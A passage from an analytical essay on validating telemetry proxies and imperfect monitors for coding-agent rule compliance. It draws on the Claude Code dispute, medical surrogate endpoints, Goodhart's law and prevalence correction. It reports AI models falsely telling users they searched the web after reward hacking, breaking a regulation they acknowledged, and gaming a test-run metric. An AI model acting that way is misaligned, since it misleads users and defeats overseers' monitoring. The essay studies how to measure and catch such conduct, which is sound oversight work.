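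Some differences in accuracy don't show up in the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash lost eight points on short tasks, where there was little to summarise and each rewrite risked losing something. A harness that compacts the history only when it is nearly full would rewrite it far less often than this one, so its effects may well be smaller.

Even a milder change to the history can affect the number of tool calls. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026), a model shortened the agent's earlier reasoning but left the messages, tool calls and results unchanged. Four models each attempted 50 coding tasks with their normal history and with two shortened versions of it. Depending on the model and version, the number of tool calls changed by between −29.8% and +19.8%, and the number of solved tasks changed by at most three. Hristov ran each task once per condition,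 so some of the variation in calls is probably noise, and 50 tasks are too few to show that quality stayed the same. Still, a monitor would have flagged both the largest fall and the largest rise, even though nobody had changed the agent's instructions.

### Claude Code in early 2026

A dispute about Claude Code shows how these causes combine in real work, and how easily people can turn a change in tool use into a claim about rules. The developer benvanik (2026) published an analysis of 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files, covering 30 January to 1 April, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the text from the developer's logs. Stella Laurenzo, a director at AMD, filed a GitHub issue with the same figures, and TechRadar reported them to a wider audience in *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

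The analysis divides most of the period into three parts:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Read's share of calls | 46.5% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Edit's share of calls | 7.1% | 13.2% | 15.4% |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

From these and other figures, benvanik concluded that the agent had begun to edit without doing its research and had become worse at following the project's rule file of more than 5,000 words. According to benvanik, both changes happened because the model was reasoning less, which was linked to an update that hid its reasoning from users.

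The first conclusion has the most support, although its baseline is weak. In the earliest period, the 72 edits without a recent read were 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of only about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 for 8 to 23 March. Those 1,160 edits were 7.1% of all calls, so the agent must have made about 16,000 calls in the first two weeks. But another part of the analysis counts only 1,498 requests to the model in all of February. One request can produce several tool calls, but an average of more than ten is hard to believe, so some of the early logs are probably missing or counted differently. The developer says most of the January logs were lost.

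The ratio was also falling before the supposed turning point. It was 21.8 reads per edit in the partial week at the end of January, then 6.3, 5.2 and 2.8 in the next three weeks, so there was no stable baseline for comparison with the later weeks. A project that starts with a lot of reading and moves on to writing would show a similar decline. Even so, the ratio stayed at 3.2 or below in every week after mid-February, and a change that large and lasting is unlikely to be a counting artefact.

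The second conclusion requires a compliance rate, which the analysis never gives. It reports that adherence to the rule file "degraded measurably" and lists four kinds of breach, such as the return of the banned variable names `buf`, `len` and `cnt`. But it doesn't give the number of breaches in any period, or the number of occasions on which the agent could have committed them.

The share of edits without a recent read comes closest to a compliance rate. If the developer's file had contained the shop's rule to read a file before editing it, compliance would have fallen from 93.8% to 66.3%. But the analysis describes a file about naming, resource cleanup, data layout, comments and error handling, and doesn't mention such a rule. It also doesn't define "recent", so an agent that read a file once and then edited it many times over a long session might count as not having read it.

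The other apparent evidence of rule-breaking comes from a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent is about to stop work. The developer's hook searched the agent's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "known limitation" or "should I continue", and made the agent carry on if it found one. Several of the phrases correspond to rules in the project's file. According to the analysis, the hook fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before 8 March.

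That zero is only meaningful if the hook was already running. According to benvanik, each phrase went into the script after a specific incident, and the hook had been unnecessary in the good period. This suggests that the developer wrote the hook around the time the count begins, though the analysis gives no date. If so, the zero reflects missing data. Searching the old messages for the same phrases would have given a real baseline, but the analysis doesn't describe such a search. The total is also uncertain, because the counts for the five categories of phrase add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Some of the alarms in March were probably real breaches, but the hook's counts can't show whether such breaches had become more common.

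The developer's way of working changed during the same weeks. In February the developer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March between five and more than ten across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the developer typed about the same number of prompts (5,608 and 5,701). The agents were working with much less guidance per request, and often on different code. Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts for part of a job, made 26% of the requests in March. If a subagent reads a file and reports back, the main agent may edit that file without having opened it.

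The developer presents the growth as an unlucky coincidence with the decline, and estimates that it explains only part of the extra requests. The effect of the growth on the reading figures is unknown, because the analysis doesn't compare February with March for the same project and the same number of parallel sessions. The growth can't explain the fall in mid-February, which came before it.

### The disputed cause

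The analysis attributes the drop in quality to hidden reasoning because the dates seemed to match. Claude Code began removing the model's reasoning from the developer's logs on 5 March. By 8 March it was missing from more than half of the reasoning blocks, and users were complaining about quality that day. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the update changed only what the interface displayed, not how much the model reasoned.

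The developer's own estimates support him on this point. Each block of reasoning has a signature whose length correlates with the length of the reasoning (0.971 across 7,146 blocks), so benvanik could estimate the length even when the text was missing. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 after the text had disappeared completely. Nearly all of the fall therefore came before the removal.

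The model may still have reasoned less for some other reason and read less as a result. An experiment by Sourati and colleagues makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. When they turned on medium reasoning for GPT-5.4, the share of questions it answered without any tool fell from 24% to 8% on one benchmark, and its accuracy nearly doubled. The same kind of change had little effect on GPT-5.5.

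In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that some users had been getting worse results and named three changes to its products:

| Date | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April |
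| 16 April | An instruction to write less text | 20 April |

The second of these is a compaction failure, which Anthropic says led to forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Willison (2026) took the postmortem to show that the complaints had a real basis and that the problem was in the harness, not the models.

None of the three changes can explain why reading began to fall. The ratio was already down to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The bug overlapped with only the last few days of the developer's data, and the third change came after the data ended. The lower default effort may have contributed to the further decline in March, when the ratio reached 1.7.

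Cherny mentioned another change, not included in the postmortem, that fits the February timing better. On 9 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a default setting that lets the model decide how long to reason. If the developer switched to the new model immediately, both the model and its reasoning settings changed just before the ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The analysis doesn't separate its figures by model, so this is only a possible explanation. Anthropic has an interest in how the episode looks, but the dates are evidence against the hidden reasoning as the cause, and equally against Anthropic's three changes as a full explanation.

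Of the three conclusions, the change in tool use holds up, though its size is somewhat uncertain. The claim that the hidden reasoning caused it does not hold up, and nobody has established what did. The claim about the rule file is unproven but may well be true, since the developer saw specific breaches and interrupted the agent far more often, 5.9 times per thousand tool calls in March against 0.9 in early February. But people interrupt an agent for many reasons, and they watch it more closely once they distrust it.

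The logs did show that something deserved attention when Anthropic says it could not reproduce the problems in its internal use or evaluations. They could probably also have settled the question about the rules, because the arguments of the Edit calls contain the code that the agent wrote. A short script could have calculated the share of new variables in each period that avoided the banned names, which would have given a compliance rate for one rule before and after the change.

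## When one measure can stand in for another

Drift is a poor general measure of compliance, but a team may still find a narrower figure that works on its own sessions. For example, the shop might label a few hundred edits by hand and find that its agent follows the coding conventions more often in sessions where it reads more files per edit. Premise 5 is that such a relation will still hold for new models and new tasks, and when someone tries to raise the figure. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied for decades when one measure can stand in for another, because they often can't observe what they care about or can't wait for it.

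### Construct validity

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 for tests of things like anxiety, which have no single observable criterion. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to computer systems in 2021. They distinguished the construct, which is what someone wants to measure, from the procedure that produces the number, and argued that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between the two.

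"This agent follows our instructions" is a construct in this sense, because the claim describes a general tendency that covers rules and occasions nobody has looked at. Anyone with the command can check whether an agent used pnpm for one installation, so that is not a construct.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about its target. To be a valid measure of rule-following in this sense, the shop's ratio of reads per edit should rise and fall with direct labels of compliance, reflect all the important rules in the file, and predict compliance in later sessions. It should not vary with unrelated things such as how unfamiliar the code is, but in the month the shop's agent spent reading old code, the ratio rose for a reason unrelated to any rule.

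Benchmark designers often leave these questions open too. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resemble real work, so the 53.4% figure doesn't measure how many benchmarks are valid.

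One of their examples shows that a measure that is sound in one setting can mislead in another. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers, where such models struggle.

### A better reading and more deaths

Medicine holds proxies to a stricter standard because doctors act on them. A surrogate endpoint is a measure, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that researchers use in a trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients, often because that outcome takes years to appear.

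The best-known failure of a stand-in measure concerns irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also save lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors tried the study drugs on 2,309 patients. Extra beats initially stopped or became less frequent in 1,727 of them, and the doctors then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

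NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug on the proxy measure, suppression of irregular heartbeats, so a drug that never worked on the heartbeats can't explain the extra deaths. The researchers could not explain them, according to the abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

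In the same year, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a demanding condition for calling a measure a surrogate. If *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate must predict the outcome, and also knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve that prediction. If extra heartbeats had met both conditions, fewer of them would have meant fewer deaths, regardless of what reduced them.

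For an agent, *T* is compliance, *S* is the telemetry figure (here, reads per edit) and *Z* is whatever the team changed, such as the model, the harness or the wording of the rule file. For *S* to stand in for *T*, sessions with the same reads per edit would need to have the same chance of compliance before and after the change.

A very strong correlation between two measures does not guarantee that one can stand in for the other. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, illustrate this with two trial groups. Within each group, the surrogate and the outcome lie exactly on a straight line. When the lines have different slopes, the surrogate can be lower in one group than in the other while the outcome is higher.

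The same could happen with two versions of a harness. Suppose that under the old version, the percentage of edits that follow the conventions is always 10 times the number of reads per edit. The new version shows the agent only the relevant part of each file, and the percentage is always 20 times the number of reads per edit. The average falls from six reads per edit to four. Someone who had only the log and the old ratio would conclude that compliance fell from 60% to 40%, when it actually rose to 80%.

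Baker and Kramer also give a real case in which changes in one measure predicted the wrong direction of effect on another. People with low cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, and hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol. Many researchers therefore expected the therapy to protect the heart, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events, presumably because the hormones also did harm by some other route. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do reduce cardiac events, so whether cholesterol can stand in for cardiac events depends on the treatment.

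### Forcing the agent to read

In a hypothetical study of ten coding models, those that read more before editing also follow the shop's coding conventions more often. On average, the share of edits that follow the conventions rises linearly from 60% at two reads per edit to 90% at six. The shop's own model makes two reads per edit and follows the conventions in 60% of its edits.

To improve compliance, the team changes the harness so that the agent must reread each file immediately before editing it. The ratio rises from two to three, and the line predicts that compliance will rise to 67.5%, but it stays at 60%. The agent had usually seen the file already, and it learned nothing new about the conventions from the extra read. In the study, more careful models had both read more and followed the conventions more, whereas the new harness added reads without making the model more careful.

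Prentice's condition fails here because compliance depends on whether the model chose to read. At three reads per edit, a model that chose to read complies 67.5% of the time, and a model that had to read complies 60%. The correlation across the ten models was real and would still be useful for guessing which of two unfamiliar models follows conventions better, but it doesn't show what happens to compliance when someone changes the ratio of reads to edits.

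It's also possible that forcing the agent to read a neighbouring file written in the house style would help, because the agent might copy the style. The team can find out only by measuring compliance directly with and without the forced read.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people who plan trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Baker and Kramer discuss an alternative: collect many past trials and check whether treatments that changed the surrogate more also changed the outcome more. They add that there is seldom enough data and that the predictions can be very uncertain.

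Software teams can test a proxy more easily than doctors can, because a team can try twenty changes to its harness and rule file in a few weeks. For each change, it can compare the change in reads per edit with the change in compliance. If the two rise and fall together across all twenty, that is much better evidence for the proxy than a correlation across models. But the team has to label compliance directly for all twenty changes, and the proxy still might not hold for a later change of a different kind.

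### From rules that are easy to check to the others

Compliance with some rules can itself serve as a proxy for compliance with others. A dashboard might show that an agent keeps 90% of the rules a script can check, and readers will tend to assume that it keeps a similar share of the rest.

If a script can check 12 of the 30 rules in a file and the agent's average compliance on those is 90%, its average over all 30 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on the other 18. A narrower estimate requires evidence that the agent complies with those 18 at a similar rate. When Voria and colleagues used scripts to check compliance, agents followed most of the tested instructions either always or never, which is some reason to doubt that the rates would be similar.

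Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran a more direct test, with 4,416 trials of long conversations across 12 models. In each trial, the model investigated a simulated fault in a web application and read a file of eight formatting rules near the start. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a script checked the report against all eight rules.

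The clearest result came from Mistral Large 3 in the trials without extra tools. Two of the required phrases stayed at 100% throughout and the third at 93% or above, while compliance with the ban on bullet points kept falling:

| Turn | Includes the incident number | Contains no bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% |

A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have shown a perfect score at every stage. A score that stays constant can't be used to track changes in another measure, even if a script records it accurately.

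Gamage's data support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that compliance decays for prohibitions but persists for requirements. Each percentage comes from 30 trials, and the large fall is mainly in one rule. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, to 53% by turn 25, but its compliance with the bans on the word "however" and on the first person stayed at 90% or above. Gamage had results for individual rules from four models and found this difference between prohibitions and requirements in three of them. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, kept every rule almost every time. Models can also fail to meet requirements. Qwen 3.5, one of the three, ended its replies with a required marker only 23% to 47% of the time.

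The reason is also uncertain. A model can see its own earlier replies, and once several of them contain the incident number, it may copy the pattern. A reply without bullet points leaves less of a pattern to copy. Gamage raises this possibility but could not separate it from his preferred explanation, that the model pays less attention to the rules as the conversation grows. All eight rules were about formatting, and he says nobody has tested whether compliance with bans on actions such as revealing passwords declines at the same rate. The study does show that compliance with one rule can be useless for predicting compliance with another in the same reply.

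### A reflection agent that almost never challenged anyone

The most detailed comparison of checkable and less checkable rules comes from outside coding. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), written for a conference next year, examines a GPT-4o agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers over four days. A randomised trial had compared the agent with a written questionnaire, first with students and then with a national sample. The team rewrote the agent's system prompt between the two studies, which allowed a comparison of its behaviour under two sets of instructions.

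| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction on length | Keep replies concise | One or two sentences |
| Replies of at most two sentences | 24% | 72% |
| Instruction on challenging the user | None | Ask "gently challenging" questions |
| Turns that contained a challenge | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The length rule seems to have worked fairly well. The instruction to challenge people apparently had no effect, since the agent challenged them just as rarely without it. A team that checked only reply length would have seen a good result and missed the other instruction's failure.

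The 1.2% is not a compliance rate, because the prompt didn't say how often to challenge, and an agent that challenged people in every turn would be exhausting to talk to. But participants in the second study received an average of about 57 agent turns each, and the agent never challenged 55% of participants, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the instruction.

The study has other limitations. The trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the questionnaire but not to a prompt, and the participants differed between the two prompts. Two human coders also agreed less about what counts as a challenge than about anything else (a kappa of 0.34), although kappa is low partly because challenges were rare.

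Ease of checking didn't reliably predict whether the agent followed a rule in the study by Nepal and colleagues, which is one more reason not to extend a score from the checked rules to the rest. They summarise their results by saying that the agent followed only rules that someone could grade from its output, but some checkable rules failed too. The first prompt required the agent to ask one question at a time, yet 39% of its turns contained several. It also required at least fifteen responses from the user per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. A rule about manner may have had some effect, since the share of turns with praise or reassurance fell from 84% to 52% under a prompt with a stronger warning against automatic approval.

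Signs that the agent has the rule in mind don't help much either. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models recommend suppliers under an environmental regulation that made the permitted suppliers almost twice as expensive. The models broke the regulation more than 6,000 times and mentioned it in their stated reasoning in 96% of those cases. A monitor that treated a mention of the rule as a sign of compliance would have passed nearly every violation.

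### When the measure becomes a target

So far, the problem has been that a proxy may not carry over to a new setting. A further problem arises when people start to use the proxy to steer the agent. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. All of them could happen to the shop:

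| Type | What goes wrong | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The wording of the rule file with the most reads per edit happened to get tasks that needed more reading |
| Extremal | The relation breaks down at extreme values | Six reads per edit suggests care, but sixty suggests that the agent is lost |
| Causal | Someone raises the score without affecting the goal | The harness forces a read before each edit |
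| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the measure | Staff with a target for test runs add runs that check nothing |

Regressional error is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy, but it's often mild. Suppose reads per edit and compliance have a linear relation with a correlation of 0.7, and the team picks a wording whose reads per edit are two standard deviations above average. The team should expect compliance to be 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is a smaller gain but still a good one.

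Choosing by the proxy can do more damage when the proxy's errors are occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the law has only a weak effect. But if very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score tends to go with a worse result. The longest sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data had extreme numbers of tool calls. If reads per edit behaves similarly, the sessions at the top of the shop's ranking may be the wrong ones to copy.

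The forced read belongs to the causal type. A similar problem affects reward models, which score answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make the answers more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial type with a story, possibly apocryphal, about colonial India, where people began to breed cobras because the authorities paid for dead ones. Something similar could happen at the shop without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the owner starts to report test runs per commit, and a developer adds a line to AGENTS.md that asks the agent to keep the figure above two. The agent now runs the tests for the order page twice with no edit in between. Test runs per commit rise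 from 1.2 to 2.4, but the share of commits that follow a full, passing test run stays at 76%, because the extra runs test the same code again. Before the change, a rise in test runs might have indicated better testing, but now it mostly reflects the new line in the file.

AI Productivity reports that OpenAI used unreleased models to generate new answers to real ChatGPT conversations, then searched those answers for misbehaviour. Some models used the browser tool as a calculator and told the user that they had searched the web. OpenAI traced this to a bug in the training of GPT-5.1, which had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Counting browser calls would have made these models seem diligent about looking things up, but anyone who read the arguments of those calls would have seen that they were doing arithmetic.

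This happened in training, where a reward affects the model far more strongly than a shop's dashboard does. It doesn't show how often coding agents run tests without purpose in ordinary use. Good figures on that are lacking, and a log of tool names couldn't provide them.

### How long a validation lasts

Baker and Kramer point out that every method of predicting an outcome from a surrogate assumes that the new study closely resembles the old ones. For an AI agent, that assumption may not hold for long. During the weeks of the Claude Code dispute, the model, its default settings and the developer's projects all changed.

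Okamoto and colleagues found that a small change to a prompt can sharply reduce some models' compliance. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied 100% of the time. Anyone who validated a monitor under that prompt would have had reason to treat the ten as interchangeable. When the prompt also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34% and Gemma 4 31B to 48%. General benchmark scores did not predict whose compliance would fall, so Okamoto and colleagues recommend measuring each model's compliance directly.

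A change in the mix of tasks can reverse the relation between a behavioural measure and compliance, even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Suppose the shop's agent makes two reads per edit on small fixes and follows the conventions in 95% of those edits. On large rewrites, it makes six reads per edit and follows the conventions in 70%. If rewrites grow from 20% to 50% of edits, the overall average rises from 2.8 to 4.0 reads per edit, while compliance falls from 90% to 82.5%. Someone who had concluded from the ten-model study that more reading means better compliance would wrongly report an improvement.

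Some proxies stay valid longer because the harness enforces their link to compliance. If the harness blocks every commit that doesn't follow a full, passing test run, each successful commit is evidence that the agent complied with the test rule. This holds for any model until someone changes the harness or gives the agent another way to commit.

### What it costs to check again

A defender of telemetry can fairly reply that none of this rules out a proxy, because the team can revalidate it whenever something changes. Premise 5 then depends on the team keeping the validation up to date. The team should revalidate when the model, the harness, the available tools or the rule file changes, when the agent starts a kind of work the original sample didn't include, and when anyone starts rewarding better scores. Regular checks are also sensible, since model providers can change a model without telling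 their customers.

Nepal and colleagues give an idea of the work involved. Two people coded 40 turns for practice, revised their definitions, and then each coded another 200 turns independently. The researchers tested four language models against the labels the two coders agreed on. A mid-priced model was accurate enough for ten of the twelve measures, and a more capable one handled the other two. The chosen models then labelled all 17,930 turns. The definitions and procedure can be reused for the next agent, but someone still has to check the model's accuracy on that agent's output.

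The number of labels needed depends on how strong the relation originally was. Suppose edits originally kept a rule 90% of the time in the shop's high-ratio sessions and 75% of the time in its low-ratio sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size again at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 100 independent edits from each group. If the original figures were 90% and 85%, it needs about 680 from each. For a rule that calls for judgement, two developers might each spend ten minutes on an edit. Each revalidation would then take about 67 hours of developer time for the strong proxy and about 450 for the weak one.

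To avoid some full revalidations, the team could label 20 edits from high-ratio sessions after each update and revalidate fully only if 14 or fewer kept the rule. If compliance in these sessions is still 90%, this check gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. If compliance has dropped to 50%, the check catches the drop about 98% of the time. It takes under seven hours, but it would usually miss a fall to 80%. It also can't detect whether compliance in low-ratio sessions has risen to the same level, which would make the ratio useless for predicting compliance.

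A proxy is easiest to revalidate for the rules where the team needs it least. For the pnpm rule, a script can label thousands of installations with almost no effort, but the same script can also check every session directly. A proxy would save the most work on rules such as "Prefer the smallest change that fixes the cause", but each revalidation for those rules takes days of developers' time and depends on labels that the developers may dispute.

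## Estimating a compliance rate from an imperfect monitor

Premise 6 is that whoever relies on the monitor knows its remaining errors, and that they are small enough for the claim in question. Suppose the shop's team wants to know how often its agent runs the tests before a commit. For privacy, the full traces stay on the developers' machines, and the team receives only the names, times and durations of tool calls. Its monitor flags a session if no Bash call after the last edit lasted long enough to be a full test run. The monitor raises a false alarm when the tests finish unusually fast, and misses a violation when the agent runs a slow build instead of the tests.

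In this invented example, the agent runs 10,000 sessions in a month and makes exactly one commit in each, so the share of sessions without a violation is also the compliance rate. The agent breaks the rule in 2% of sessions. The monitor flags 80% of the violating sessions (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the compliant ones unflagged (its specificity).

### Why most of the alarms are wrong

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
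|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, or about 25%, are correct, although the monitor raises no alarm in 95% of compliant sessions. There are 49 compliant sessions for every violating one, so the 5% error rate on compliant sessions produces most of the alarms. If the agent broke the rule in 20% of sessions, 80% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

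The alarm rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true violation rate. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) makes the same point about medicine, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The alarm rate also understates improvement, because it would fall only from 6.5% to 5% if the agent stopped breaking the rule altogether.

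A sensitivity of 80% is optimistic for a monitor that has so little information. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a system that looks for policy violations in agents' records. The system caught 63.6% of violations, and 79.8% when the agents also logged structured information about policy-relevant events.

### Correcting the alarm rate

Some alarms come from violations that the monitor catches, and the rest from compliant sessions that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true violation rate,

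alarm rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 2%, which is correct. The monitor's alarm rate would be 5% if no session had a violation and 80% if every session did. The observed rate of 6.5% is 1.5 points above the bottom of that 75-point range, or 2% of the way up.

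The correction works only if the team knows the monitor's error rates very accurately. Suppose it assumes a specificity of 95% and is slightly wrong:

| True specificity | Alarm rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| 97% | 4.5% | −0.6% |

An error of one point in the specificity changes the estimate by about two thirds of its value. The last estimate is impossible, because the alarm rate is below the 5% that the team expects from false alarms alone. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to software for such corrections, warns of this problem and adds that exact error rates are very hard to obtain in practice. Errors in the sensitivity matter less here. If the sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 1.7%.

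To learn the specificity to within one point with 95% confidence, the team would have to check about 1,800 compliant sessions directly.

### Why checking the alarms is not enough

The team might start by reading the traces behind all 650 alarms. It would find the 160 violations and learn that the violation rate is at least 1.6%. But those traces wouldn't show how many violations the monitor missed in the other 9,350 sessions. Its sensitivity would be 100% if it missed none, but 10% if it missed 1,440.

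Medical researchers have this problem too. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a general requirement for tests that use an imperfect labeller: every failure must have some chance of being checked against the true label. Otherwise, testers may never detect some kinds of failure. If the shop's team reads only flagged sessions, it will never discover that its monitor misses violations when builds are slow.

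A random sample of all sessions meets the requirement. If the team checks 500 of them, it can expect about ten violations, of which the monitor will have flagged around eight. Ten violations are too few to measure sensitivity well, because eight out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%. Published tests can have the same weakness. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* acknowledges that one of its three benchmarks contained only eight violations.

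### Combining the monitor with direct labels

Once the team has 500 random labels, it can also estimate the violation rate from them alone. If the true rate is 2%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. The monitor is worth using for this purpose only if it reduces that margin.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to combine a small labelled sample with a large number of machine predictions. For a rate, the estimate is

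alarm rate in the other sessions − (alarm rate in the sample − violation rate in the sample)

The part in brackets measures the monitor's error. It will average 6.5 − 2.0 = 4.5 points in the shop's sample, and subtracting this from the 6.5% for the other 9,500 sessions gives 2%. The team doesn't need to know the monitor's sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is right on average however bad the monitor is.

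Here, however, the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.0 points. The monitor is wrong in 530 of the 10,000 sessions (490 false alarms and 40 misses), while only 200 sessions contain a violation. The size of the monitor's error is therefore harder to estimate from 500 labels than the violation rate. For rare violations, this method helps only if the monitor makes fewer errors than there are violations.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledged that inaccurate predictions could make the original method worse than labels alone, and added a weight λ to fix this:

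violation rate in the sample + λ × (alarm rate in the other sessions − alarm rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the monitor, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best λ for the shop is about 0.23. If the sample happens to have an alarm rate of 7.5%, one percentage point above that of the other sessions, it probably also contains slightly more violations than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate by 0.23 percentage points.

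The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these margins for the shop:

| Method, with 500 random labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±1.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the labels | ±2.7 points |

With the best weight, combining the 500 labels with telemetry from the other 9,500 sessions gives an estimate as precise as about 604 labels would give alone. That is a useful but small gain of about a hundred labels. More telemetry would add little. Even an unlimited number of monitored sessions would raise the equivalent to only about 611 labels, because the gain depends on how well the alarms track the violations. The margins of error are approximate, since the sample will contain only about ten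 violations and a rate can't be negative.

### Recent work on model judges

Most recent work on these corrections concerns language models that judge other models' answers, but the statistics are the same for any yes-or-no monitor. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is more precise than plain prediction-powered inference, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. They also compared the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, with labels for a tenth of the votes. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on average, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++.

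In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can still be accurate when the labelled sample comes from a different period. Suppose the shop's labels are from last month, when the violation rate was 2%, and the rate has since risen to 4%. The alarm rate is now 8%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts last month's error of 4.5 points and gives 3.5%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 4%.

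This advantage disappears if the monitor's error rates have also changed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected scores put it 13 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, made the error worse and put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

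The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

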